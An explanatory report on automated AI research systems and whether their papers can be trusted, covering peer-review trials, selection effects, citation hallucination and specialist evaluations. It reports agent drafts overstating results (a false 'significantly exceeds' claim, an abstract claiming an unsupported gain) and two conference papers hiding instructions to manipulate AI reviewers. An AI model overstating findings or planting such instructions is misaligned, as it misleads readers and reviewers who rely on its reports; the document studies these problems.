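# Automated AI scientist systems and whether their research can be trusted

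## How automated research systems work, and what scientists rely on to trust a paper

An automated research system, also called an AI scientist, is a program that carries a study from question to written paper with little or no human help. Nearly all current systems run on agents, which are language models that work toward a goal in steps, using tools to do things such as run code and search the web. The system proposes an idea, searches the literature, writes and runs the code for an experiment, analyzes the results and drafts a manuscript in the usual form. Scientists who read it have to decide whether to believe it, and on what grounds.

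Until recently, hardly anyone faced that decision. The Japanese company Sakana AI and its university partners first described a system called The AI Scientist in 2024. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, at least three organizations announced their first "AI-generated" results in 2025: Sakana AI, the Autoscience Institute and the nonprofit lab FutureHouse. The journal *Nature* published an article on The AI Scientist in March 2026. By June of that year, Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, listed 139 public code repositories and 101 papers on systems of this kind. Their list includes benchmarks and software libraries, so the number of systems that do research is smaller.

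### Before language models

Researchers have been trying to automate science for about sixty years. DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s, took the mass spectrum of an unknown compound (a record of the masses of its fragments) and worked out which molecular structures could have produced it. The program generated candidate structures and rejected those that broke rules supplied by chemists. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces this work from DENDRAL through BACON, which searched tables of numbers for equations and rediscovered known scientific laws, to a 1990 system in which an AI program controlled laboratory equipment for the first time.

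Ross King also built the next machine in that line, a "Robot Scientist" called Adam that went into service at the end of 2005 (*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*). Adam studied yeast. Biologists believed that yeast makes certain enzymes, the proteins that drive chemical reactions in a cell, but they didn't know which genes held the instructions for some of them. Adam's software combined a logical model of yeast metabolism with gene databases to propose candidate genes. For each candidate, it designed a test to grow a strain without the gene, add chosen nutrients, and see whether the growth curve differed from that of ordinary yeast. Robot arms, incubators and plate readers ran the tests, and other software compared the curves with the hypotheses.

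King, Rowland and colleagues (2009), in *The Automation of Science*, reported 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve with no earlier support were statistically significant in Adam's own experiments. Because growth is indirect evidence, the researchers purified the proteins from three of the genes and measured the enzyme activity by hand. The results supported the hypotheses for all three. They also searched the literature and found strong existing evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses, which Adam had treated as open only because its database was incomplete. These six served as an unplanned check on the method, and the same search turned up one possible error. The researchers described the new knowledge as "of a modest kind".

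Adam could do this because people had first written out yeast metabolism in formal logic. This limited Adam to one kind of question, but it also let people inspect each step. Research of this type continues. Bjurström, Gower and colleagues published further yeast work, *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists* (2026), in the same month as the *Nature* article.

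Language models removed the need to encode a field by hand. A model that reads papers and writes code can attempt a study in any area where the experiment runs on a computer, and early systems such as Coscientist and ChemCrow also connected models to chemistry tools. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Autonomous Research Agents* that older systems usually combined the search for a result with a means of checking it, while language-model agents kept only the search. They note exceptions such as FunSearch, which accepts a program from a language model only after an automatic evaluator has run and scored it, but most research questions have no such evaluator.

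### The AI Scientist, step by step

The AI Scientist is the automated research system that scientists discuss most. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. One extends working code that people supply. The other, called template-free, starts from a broad topic in machine learning and writes its own code.

Human researchers wrote the *Nature* article about the system. The system generated a separate paper, which reported a negative result on a training technique called compositional regularization. Reviewers for a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) scored that paper above the bar for acceptance.

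A run begins with an archive of ideas, each with a title, a hypothesis and an experimental plan. The preprint *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts, which describe the model as an ambitious PhD student and list its existing ideas so that the next one will differ. In the version of the system with supplied code, the model also rates each idea from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility.

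The model then searches for each idea on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and drops the idea if it finds a close precedent. The version with supplied code allows up to ten rounds of searching, each returning the abstracts of the top ten results. The search can miss an older paper that uses different vocabulary, and a language model both generates the idea and judges whether it is new.

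The system runs its experiments as a tree search. Each node is one attempt, consisting of a plan, a script, its results and its plots. A model writes the plan and the script, and the system immediately runs the script, with a limit of one hour. If the code crashes, the system labels the node "buggy" and may repair it later. If the code runs, a model that can read images inspects the plots, and the node is also labeled buggy if they have a fault such as a missing legend. Another model then chooses the most promising working nodes to extend, based on the performance figures, the course of training and the quality of the plots. The system extends several branches in parallel.

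This search happens four times over, in stages:

1. A preliminary investigation, which ends when a basic prototype runs.
2. Tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes before training. It ends when training has become stable and the code has run on at least two datasets.
3. The main research agenda, which continues until the computing budget is used up.
4. Ablation studies, which remove or alter one component at a time to see what it contributes, again until the budget runs out.

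At the end of each stage a model chooses the best node, and the next stage grows from it.

Readers have reason to be careful here because the system tries many variants and carries forward those that look best. If the paper then reports the best result without the number of attempts, readers can mistake a lucky result for a solid one, a fault known as post-hoc selection. As a partial remedy, the designers had some nodes repeat an experiment with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run) and others combine the repeats into a mean and a spread. This shows roughly how much chance affects one result, but not how many other branches the search abandoned.

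For the write-up, a model fills in a conference template from the notes and plots. It searches for related work over up to 20 rounds and writes a short justification for each citation, while the image-reading model compares figures with their captions. An "Automated Reviewer" then produces five reviews of the finished paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, and a further model call merges them into one decision. Lu and colleagues found that these decisions match real conference decisions about as well as human reviewers match each other. The whole run takes from several hours to more than 15.

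Lu and colleagues list naive ideas, code that does not implement the idea, duplicated figures, and inaccurate citations as common failures of the system. They used models from 2025 or earlier, so these failures may be more or less common with current models. The selection built into the tree search does not depend on the model.

### How much the people do

Systems differ widely in how much they leave to people. King proposes six levels, from 0, where AI performs only the calculations someone asks for, to 5, where a system finds important problems by itself and invents methods for working on them. At level 3, a system runs and interprets experiments to answer a question that people have set. At level 4, it also forms its own questions within a broad field.

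Three examples, ordered from most to least human direction, cover most of what is in use. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) presents SAGA, which has a "co-pilot" mode in which scientists accept or revise every new objective and analysis, and the software does the work in between. The system in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) has a semi-autonomous mode in which a software agent decides after each research cycle whether to continue or pause for human feedback. It pauses, for example, when the question is ambiguous or when the next steps point in incompatible directions. The AI Scientist completes a full run without human intervention.

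For The AI Scientist's workshop trial, Lu and colleagues picked the most promising outputs at each stage and chose three manuscripts to submit, without editing the text. They point out that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, but among many others and at greater total cost. This supports the claim that the system wrote the papers, but it doesn't show what its average paper is like. Partly because of this kind of human involvement, surveys disagree on how autonomous the system is. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) classifies it as "Human-Verified, AI-Executed", well short of autonomy, because people still decide whether to accept what it produces. The disagreement is mostly over whether to judge autonomy by who does the work, almost all of which the system does itself, or by who has the authority to accept a result, which remains with people.

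More autonomy does not bring more checking. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that closed the whole loop from one experiment to the next. In seven, the loop was a mechanical re-run. In another, only the system's own authors vouched for its validation. Only one, a materials-science system that predates language-model agents, had outside validation inside the loop. These counts are rough, because a second coder agreed less often on autonomy than on simpler items. King points out that a level 5 system may still produce trivial or incorrect work.

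What a paper is called also depends on the amount of human input. In an AI-generated paper, both the research and the text come mainly from an AI system. An AI-assisted paper is the work of human researchers who used AI for part of it, such as coding or wording. There is a broad gray area between the two. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) recommends that the researcher bring an idea and a plan, let an agent experiment for hours or days, and inspect its report from time to time. The resulting paper counts as AI-assisted because a person set the question and guided the work, though the agent may have run every experiment. Papers by Carl, the Autoscience Institute's system, had what Undark calls "varying levels of human input".

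Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin used AI to help produce their survey, and they are unusually open about how. A coding agent wrote the record for each repository and paper, while they set the scope, settled contested cases and reviewed the result. They then checked a subset of the agent's classifications against the original material. In the four categories that support their main findings, none of 176 classifications contradicted the source. In a looser category, membership of a design pattern, 10 of 64 did.

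### Where papers appear

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review, usually on a server such as arXiv. Moderators screen it lightly and do not vouch for its results. The AI Scientist first became known through a preprint, and anyone who cited the system before its *Nature* article appeared was relying on one. Sakana AI says the article came after a year and a half of work on the project.

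In peer review, an editor or conference committee sends a manuscript to several researchers in the field, who list its strengths and weaknesses and recommend accepting or rejecting it. The process is often double-blind, meaning authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. *Nature* made outside refereeing compulsory only in 1973 (Mo, 2026, *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*). Reviewers judge the manuscript but seldom rerun the experiments, and in many fields they never see the code.

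In most sciences the prestigious venue is a journal, but in machine learning it is the main conference, a selective annual meeting that publishes full papers. Workshops are smaller gatherings attached to a conference, each on one theme, and they accept a larger share of submissions. ICLR's main conference accepted 32% of submissions in 2025, while the workshop that considered The AI Scientist's paper accepted 70%. Papers accepted at either have passed peer review, but passing it at a workshop means much less than passing it at the main conference.

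Reviewers often disagree, even at top venues. In 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. According to figures that Lu and colleagues reproduce, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Acceptance is therefore some evidence that a paper is good, but it has never been strong evidence that a particular result is true.

### The claim, the process and the person

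Someone who relies on a paper may be trusting the claim, the process that produced it, or a person who takes responsibility for it. Human research usually offers all three together, so few readers need to consider them separately, but readers of automated research have to.

Trust in a claim ultimately depends on replication, which means that other people repeat the experiment or check the proof and get the same answer. Where the idea came from doesn't matter. Mo uses the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification. The chemist August Kekulé said he found the structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists accept the structure because of the evidence that followed. By the same reasoning, a correct proof from an AI system is as good as one from a mathematician.

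Automation doesn't change what scientists rely on to trust a paper, but it adds to an already large backlog of unchecked claims. Mo cites a 2015 project in which only 36% of psychology studies replicated with a significant result, and a survey of some 1,500 scientists in which over 70% had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment. She extrapolates that the gap between output and checking could grow between 250-fold and 30,000-fold in five years. That range deserves little weight because it is based on how quickly AI systems are becoming able to manage longer tasks, not on a count of papers, and it assumes that the human capacity to check stays constant. The prediction that the gap will grow is more believable than the projected size, since a run of The AI Scientist takes less than a day and a careful replication can take weeks.

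Trust in a process rests on methods and records. Readers who can see how the researchers gathered the data, what the code did and which runs were left out have grounds to believe a result without repeating the work. Automation could have been a clear improvement here. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* calls complete records a "natural by-product" of how robot scientists work. The record from one robot scientist, Adam, linked 6.6 million measurements to the hypotheses they tested, and King, Rowland and colleagues suggested that their article could be seen as merely a readable summary of that record.

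Language-model systems can also keep an execution log, a record of what ran and what came out, but their builders often do not publish it. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small and mostly from machine learning, though whether a file is public is fairly easy to code, and the second coder agreed more on this than on the survey's other items. Trust in the process therefore suffers largely because of what people choose not to release.

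Someone who took part in the research writes the methods section of an ordinary paper. In an AI-generated paper, a model writes that section from notes, and it can differ from the notes without anyone intending it. Long runs add to the problem. *AI in the EGI e-infrastructure* (2026), a strategy paper from a federation of research computing providers, warns that small inaccuracies grow as they pass through a chain of agent actions, and that results are hard to repeat when the underlying model changes often.

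Trust in a person rests on reputation and sanctions. A scientist who publishes nonsense loses standing, one who fabricates data can lose a career, and colleagues can question either. Automation disrupts this basis for trust most directly because, as Mo argues, an agent has no standing to lose and its answers to questions may not reflect how it reached a result. Readers outside science depend on trust in people more than specialists do. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) gives the examples of a patient weighing a treatment and a policymaker reading a climate study, who both assume the people named on a paper understand it and stand behind it.

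A human can still take on that role for an automated system's work, and Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect accountability to stay with people. How far readers can rely on that person's name depends on what the person examined. Before the workshop trial, three of the *Nature* article's authors read many of the generated papers and checked the code behind them. Someone who reads only the finished manuscript can vouch for much less.

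## Trials in which AI-written papers went through peer review

Peer review is an obvious test for an automated research system because reviewers can judge its papers without knowing where they came from. Since 2025, several developers have submitted AI-written papers for review, and some of the papers have passed. These trials differ widely in how selective the venue was and how much of the work people did.

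### The ICLR workshop trial

The developers of The AI Scientist ran the most carefully reported of these trials, at ICLR in 2025. They got permission from the conference's leadership and the organizers of one workshop. They also got approval from the University of British Columbia's research ethics board, since the human reviewers were in effect experimental subjects. The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects work on where deep learning falls short and welcomes negative results. Reviewers knew that a few submissions were AI-generated but not which ones, and they could opt out of handling any that might be. The developers committed in advance to withdrawing their papers after review, whatever the scores, because they didn't want to set a precedent for publishing such work before researchers had agreed on rules for it.

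The workshop reviewed 43 papers, three of them from The AI Scientist. Lu and colleagues report that the system generated 161 ideas, made 30 attempts at experiments and wrote 37 manuscripts to produce those three. For the paper that later did well, people chose one of 25 ideas, one of eight attempts to carry it out, and one of 24 write-ups. They rejected ideas that did not fit the workshop's theme, experiments whose code failed or did not match the hypothesis, and drafts with broken citations or missing figures. For a paper on detecting crop pests, they also found the dataset themselves and changed the prompt to favor practical subjects. The company's announcement, Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), gives a looser account, in which the team chose the three papers it thought best while allowing for variety.

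One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold and 7 means a good paper. That put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers scored too low for acceptance. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted the first paper, but the developers withdrew it before the meta-review, the step in which organizers weigh the reviews and decide. Sakana AI acknowledges that the organizers could in theory have rejected it at that point.

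At the workshop's acceptance rate of 70%, three papers of ordinary quality would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, and on average two would get in. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into such a workshop. Three papers are too few to tell whether the system was somewhat worse than the workshop's usual authors or about as good. The developers reviewed all three by the standards of ICLR's main conference and concluded that none met them, though one was good enough for a workshop. Jeff Clune, a senior member of the team, called the papers "okay but not great". He estimated that a paper cost about $140 and took up to 15 hours of running time, while Schneider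 thought a student might need a full semester for a first workshop paper.

The reviewers also missed a serious fault in the successful paper. The paper tested whether a penalty added during training helped a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, in this case arithmetic expressions, and reported that it didn't. When the developers examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, which undermines a study of how networks handle examples they have not seen. The reviewers had criticized other things, such as the weak motivation for the idea and the use of only one type of network.

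Their reviews show that a paper can receive passing scores after a shallow assessment. The reviewer who gave the 7 and claimed to be fairly confident wrote that the penalty acted on the network's internal memory. It acted on the numerical codes for the inputs, though the manuscript was unclear about this. Another reviewer gave a 6 and chose a confidence level meaning that they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper. Lu and colleagues themselves advise against taking the system's findings at face value and suggest treating its papers as hints for people to follow up.

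### Zochi, Carl and The Agentic Scientist

A few months later, a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, passed a harder test by getting into the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading venue for research on language processing. ACL received more than 8,300 submissions that year and accepted 1,700 to the main conference, about one in five (ACL, 2025). According to Intology's announcement, *zochi publishes a paper*, the final meta-review score placed the paper in the top 8.2% of submissions.

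People gave Zochi a general research area, the weaknesses of safety training in language models. The system chose a direction, devised a method, ran the experiments and wrote the text. People drew the figures, fixed formatting and small writing errors, and checked all the results and code. They also wrote the rebuttal, the reply to reviewers' objections, without using Zochi. Intology's claim that the system passed peer review "independently" goes too far, because the rebuttal is part of peer review and a good one can change a reviewer's mind. An earlier version of the paper had also been through review at an ICLR workshop. Still, if the company's account is right, the system did almost all of the research, and the paper satisfied reviewers at a selective venue. Outsiders have had little way to check how much people intervened, because Zochi is not openly available, according to Lu and colleagues.

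Carl, the Autoscience Institute's system, had three of four papers accepted at ICLR workshops in 2025 after double-blind review. Sakana AI, a competitor, disputes the significance of these acceptances. It points out that people wrote the papers' related-work sections, polished the language and edited the citations. It adds that the papers went to a "Tiny Papers" track with lower requirements than most workshops, and that the reviewers on average recommended rejection.

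*Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically* (Buntz, 2025) reports Autoscience's own complaints about Sakana AI's trial. Autoscience says that Carl had a higher acceptance rate and that its papers went through meta-review, while The AI Scientist's paper went to a niche venue for negative results. The two companies also disagree about whether Carl's papers went to standard workshops. Both have an interest in having been first, but the facts each cites about the other's trial are mostly accurate, and they are good reasons not to make much of either result. An improved version of Carl later wrote a full-length paper that an ICLR workshop track accepted. Autoscience says people changed only its citations and formatting, which would make it much closer to an AI-generated paper than Carl's first three were.

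In 2026 Sakana AI used a newer system to get a paper into the main program of ALIFE, a conference on artificial life. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail what the researchers did and what the system did. The researchers chose the topic, extending Error Diffusion, an old method of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard way of passing errors back through a network. They also chose the benchmarks and wrote rules for what counted as a valid implementation. One rule barred the system from using backpropagation in a disguised form, since a high score obtained that way would not be evidence that the method worked. Within those rules, the system proposed variants, wrote the code, ran experiments and drafted a manuscript. The researchers moved the best variant to reinforcement learning and prepared the test environments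 for it.

The researchers then checked the results against the code, added statistical analyses and corrected the text. They changed the draft's claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" a standard one to say that the two performed on par. They removed several citations that did not support the accompanying claims and added missing ones, including the original work on Error Diffusion. Before submission, they added words equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7%. After acceptance, they revised the paper in response to the reviews, adding another 32.8% and deleting 15.6%.

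The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak reject and a weak accept, and the conference accepted the paper for a talk. Lange and colleagues do not present it as the system's unaided work, and it counts as an AI-assisted paper in this report. The record of corrections may be more informative than the acceptance, because without people to check it, the manuscript would have gone to reviewers with at least one false claim of superiority. Nobody knows whether the reviewers would have noticed.

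### Agents4Science

These developers placed a handful of papers among human ones, whereas Agents4Science accepted only papers with an AI system as first author. Researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI held the online conference on October 22, 2025, and also used AI reviewers. The organizers write on the conference's website, Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), that almost all journals and conferences forbid naming an AI as an author, which gives researchers a reason to hide or play down what AI did. They argue that a venue requiring AI authorship and full disclosure would let people study AI research in the open at low risk, and that failures would also be useful.

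The Agents4Science conference received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. Three language models scored each of the other 253 from 1 to 6, and a human expert who had not seen the AI reviews then reviewed each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4. The organizers considered both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), the organizers' report, gives these figures and analyzes the submissions. About two thirds of the papers were on AI and machine learning. Only 16.7% of the accepted papers used a specialized research agent, and most authors worked with general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude. The conference therefore provides more evidence about people doing research with such models than about systems like The AI Scientist.

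Authors had to state how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analyzing the results, and writing. They used a four-level scale:

| Level | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| A | People did at least 95% |
| B | People did 50–95% |
| C | AI did 50–95% |
| D | AI did at least 95% |

Papers at level D in all four stages made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work tended to involve more human input. That may well be true, but the evidence is weak. The percentages correspond to about 59 submitted papers and seven accepted ones, and at the overall acceptance rate about 11 would have been accepted. A difference of four papers could easily be due to chance. The share of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage hardly changed, from 56.7%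 of submissions to 55.3% of acceptances. Authors also rated the AI's contribution themselves, and the venue had asked for AI-led work, so some may have overstated it.

In the reference check, an automated system searched the web for each cited title and flagged those it couldn't match as possible hallucinated references, meaning citations invented by a language model. Only 111 of the 253 papers (44%) had no flags. A failed search doesn't prove that a work doesn't exist, and obscure sources will sometimes have caused false alarms. But several authors reported the same problem without being prompted by the checker, and one wrote that a high proportion of the references their model supplied were invented or barely relevant. Authors at this conference knew that others would scrutinize their use of AI.

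The three AI reviewers used the scoring scale very differently. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.2, although all three had the same instructions, which the organizers had tuned on past ICLR papers and their human scores. The average correlation between pairs of reviewers was 0.48, so they agreed to some extent about which papers were better. On the 79 papers that a person also scored, GPT-5 differed from the human score by 0.91 points on average, Claude by 1.09 and Gemini by 2.73, which is more than half the length of the scale.

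Gemini's review called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human expert thought its authors had either not finished the experiments or picked out the positive results. Because the cutoff was an average, a paper could pass with a 6 from Gemini and only a 3 from each of the others. The AI reviewers were more useful for checking details. One flagged a statistic that was 0.0148 in a paper's text and 0.005 in its table, and all three flagged a paper whose abstract did not match its contents. These models are now more than a year old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones. A separate check found two papers with hidden instructions to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the conference accepted neither.

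Critics objected to the idea of the conference itself. Scimex's *First conference for entirely AI-authored research papers* (2025) collected comments from Australian academics, most of whom wrote before the event. Karin Verspoor of RMIT University argued that language models are poorly suited to reviewing science because it works at the edge of what is known, where they are least reliable. Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University thought the exercise would have made more sense as an experiment within a conference led by people. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney called it "a satire of the present" because he sees research as a human conversation in which a system that produces plausible text takes no part.

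Two attendees were more positive. David Powers of Flinders University thought one of the prize-winning papers was excellent and considered disclosure far more useful than a ban. Armin Chitizadeh of the University of Sydney welcomed the openness but found that the AI reviewers often missed a paper's central idea and focused on surface features. Before the conference, he had worried that they would fail to recognize real innovation. The conference could not settle whether they did, because no human expert reviewed the 174 complete papers that the AI reviewers screened out. Other researchers could still check, because the organizers published all the submissions, including rejected ones, with their reviews and statements of AI involvement. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* (2025) also lists automated audits of the papers' code.

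### What an acceptance proves

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers, shows roughly how much acceptance depends on luck. In the counts that Lu and colleagues use, both committees accepted 99 papers, both rejected 462, and they split on the remaining 203. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rates, they would have both accepted only about 53, so their decisions partly reflected the papers themselves. But of the 558 papers that one committee rejected, the other accepted 96, or 17%. An earlier NeurIPS experiment, in 2014, used fewer papers and had nearly the same outcome. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and each rejected around half of those the other accepted.

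Reviewers can also pass a paper with a serious fault, as they did with the ICLR paper, whose test data overlapped with its training data. A further difficulty with automated systems is that a developer can produce papers cheaply and need not mention the ones that fail.

Suppose that each paper from some system has a chance *p* of acceptance, and that the developer submits *n* of them. The chance that at least one gets in is

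1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 50 submissions is accepted is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Two or three acceptances would be typical. If the developer announces those and doesn't disclose the rest, the public sees the same thing as it would from a system whose papers usually pass. At Clune's estimate of $140 each, the 50 papers would cost $7,000. The calculation treats the papers as independent. If they all share a fault that reviewers reliably catch, the real chance is lower, but announcing only the acceptances would still mislead the public.

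An acceptance means little unless readers know how many papers the developer submitted. Most of the developers in this section have disclosed that number. Lu and colleagues submitted three papers to one venue, a number the organizers had agreed to beforehand, and reported all the outcomes. Autoscience reported three acceptances from its first four submissions. Intology says it submitted one paper, and Lange and colleagues say they also submitted one. Readers have to take these last three developers' word for their numbers.

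The number of submissions also excludes papers that people discarded beforehand. Lu and colleagues chose their three papers from 37 manuscripts. Eliot Cowan, who runs Autoscience, told Buntz that his company sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read. Discarding bad papers is far better than sending reviewers everything, but the acceptance rate then reflects human judgment as well as the system's ability, so it is a poor guide to the quality of the system's next paper.

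Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, published every run of a system built from an ordinary coding agent and a set of written instructions. People set only a broad area (societal problems that can be studied with open data), and the agent chose its own question. A second model criticized the candidate questions, and a third reviewed the draft. After a pilot run, Fujimura froze the system and registered a plan for five more runs. Under the plan, every run counted once it had started, and nobody could repeat or drop one after seeing the result.

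After seeing three results, Fujimura amended the plan to count the pilot as one of the five runs, so the last planned run never took place. He reports this as a deviation, and readers can allow for it because the original plan is on record. He also lists the 13 earlier runs he used to develop the instructions, with the topic of each.

All five counted runs produced a finished paper, on subjects such as mapping small wetlands and monitoring changes in tree cover. Two of the five had negative or null main results. In a third, the method under study reduced errors, but simply predicting no change did better. A developer who wanted to show only favorable results might have left these three out.

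Two outside AI models then each reviewed every final paper twice. Gemini 4 Argon rated all five as workshop level, with an average score of 5.4 out of 10. Muse Wonder gave an average of 4.1. It rated the papers as clearly workshop level in three of its ten reviews and borderline in the other seven, and never rated one good enough for a main conference. Both found the papers mostly correct but short on novelty. Fujimura did not calibrate these ratings against human decisions, and a human evaluation is still to come. The scores are only a rough guide, given how widely the AI reviewers at Agents4Science disagreed. The more reliable finding is that the system completed all five runs, with mixed results of the kind one would expect from honest reporting.

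Publishing every run prevents selection between runs, but the agent can still select results after the fact within a run. Fujimura's system labels each claim as coming from a planned or an exploratory analysis, and 54 of the 83 claims in the five papers are exploratory. In the last run, the agent tested whether satellite data helped to match wetlands with similar water patterns. Its draft abstract reported a gain, but its planned control tests with scrambled data had produced changes just as large. The reviewing model, which had the agent's plans and records as well as the draft, caught the problem, and the agent rewrote the paper to say it had not established any gain from the satellite data.

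## Specialists' judgments of AI research on questions they know

A conference reviewer usually has a few hours for a paper and may specialize in a quite different topic. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that large conferences use software to match papers with reviewers, and that NeurIPS does not expect reviewers to verify every line. Someone who has spent months on the same question knows which approaches fail, what data a convincing test would need and who has published the idea before. That person can find faults that an outsider would miss in a tidy manuscript. This kind of review is slow and expensive, so the studies that use it are small.

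### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues took two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, so an agent could not look up the answers. They gave the agent each paper's main research question and asked the paper's authors to review what it produced. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing it.

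Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute asked one question, about the "personas" of language models, which are stable habits of behavior such as cheerfulness or caution. The agent had to find out whether a persona breaks down into separate traits that people can control by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A group that includes Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto asked the other question, about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data and loses accuracy without warning when new data differ from its examples. The agent had to design an alarm that detects real drops in accuracy by using something particular to this type of model.

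The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought sufficient. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running agents. It had six days, $3,000 in credits for model calls, further credits for computing, and access to the web. It could also get comments from AI reviewers, including a subagent that saw only the finished paper. People intervened three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

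David Africa gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 ("reject"), and Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 ("strong reject"). Africa objected that the agent had picked its five main traits without a good reason. The agent also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait largely by counting words typical of it, so the measurement was partly circular.

Nguyen's review raised two problems that a careful outsider would probably have missed. He recognized the agent's proposed alarm as either an existing method or a fraction of another one, and he asked why the agent had written its own version of a competing method whose code is public. He also noticed that the main text and an appendix described two different statistical tests, which a careful outsider might have caught too.

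The agents did better at other parts of the work. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults on rented machines without help. The authors praised the literature reviews and found the agents' opening hypotheses close to their own first ideas. The persona agent produced a result that Africa thought significant. Earlier research had shown that training a model on harmful answers in a narrow area can make it behave badly in general, and the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

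Before the runs, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that the authors would give a paper at least a weak accept, and their median estimate was 30%. Most also expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which did not happen.

### Why the papers failed

After reading the logs, Kirgis and colleagues attributed the poor results to five failings. The most damaging was weak judgment about how much evidence a conclusion needs. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The persona agent had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but settled on the first after five hours because of encouraging early results.

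The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the authors later did, including that the traits were hand-picked, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims rather than redesigning the weak experiments. Africa observed that the persona agent's hypotheses became less interesting as it discarded each one.

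A researcher in that position might have started again, and the agents had time to do so. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within the first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it never looked for a seventh approach and instead wrote a paper arguing that the task could not be done. The experiment may have encouraged this by requiring a paper and giving the agent no way to report that the project had failed.

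Both agents managed their resources badly. The TabPFN agent finished with 59% of its credits unused, even though its last self-review recommended rejection. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn how long tasks take from human writing, and so do not account for being able to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

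The agents also lost track of instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had a paid credit for the best reviewing tool available to it, but only one agent used it. Better software around the model could probably fix this failing and the unspent budgets, but it is harder to see how software alone would give the agents a better sense of which experiments are worth running.

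To check whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the developer's own agent software. This agent had the opposite budget problem and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It used most of the money to try out hypotheses, leaving little for testing the best one at scale or for writing. It found a real dataset that had shifted over time or between groups, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But its experiments were again too small, and the team saw no new contribution in the paper.

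### How far these results carry

Two papers are a very small sample, and both are fairly ambitious empirical machine-learning studies. The evaluation also had no human comparison. The original authors worked for months and used far more computing, and a good researcher given six days might not have produced a NeurIPS paper either. The low scores therefore show that the agents fell short of the conference's standard, but not how they compare with a person under the same deadline. The unspent budgets are some evidence that time was not the main problem.

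Africa and Nguyen coauthored the evaluation, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa added, in a comment he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". A preference for their own work could easily lower a score. It matters less for specific criticisms, such as that the paper infers a general impossibility from a few failed signals, because any reader can assess them.

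The evaluators also have views. In Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), two leaders of the project acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI. They recruited collaborators who disagree with them, and would like to have committed opponents on the core team in future. The collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become fixed on an early idea.

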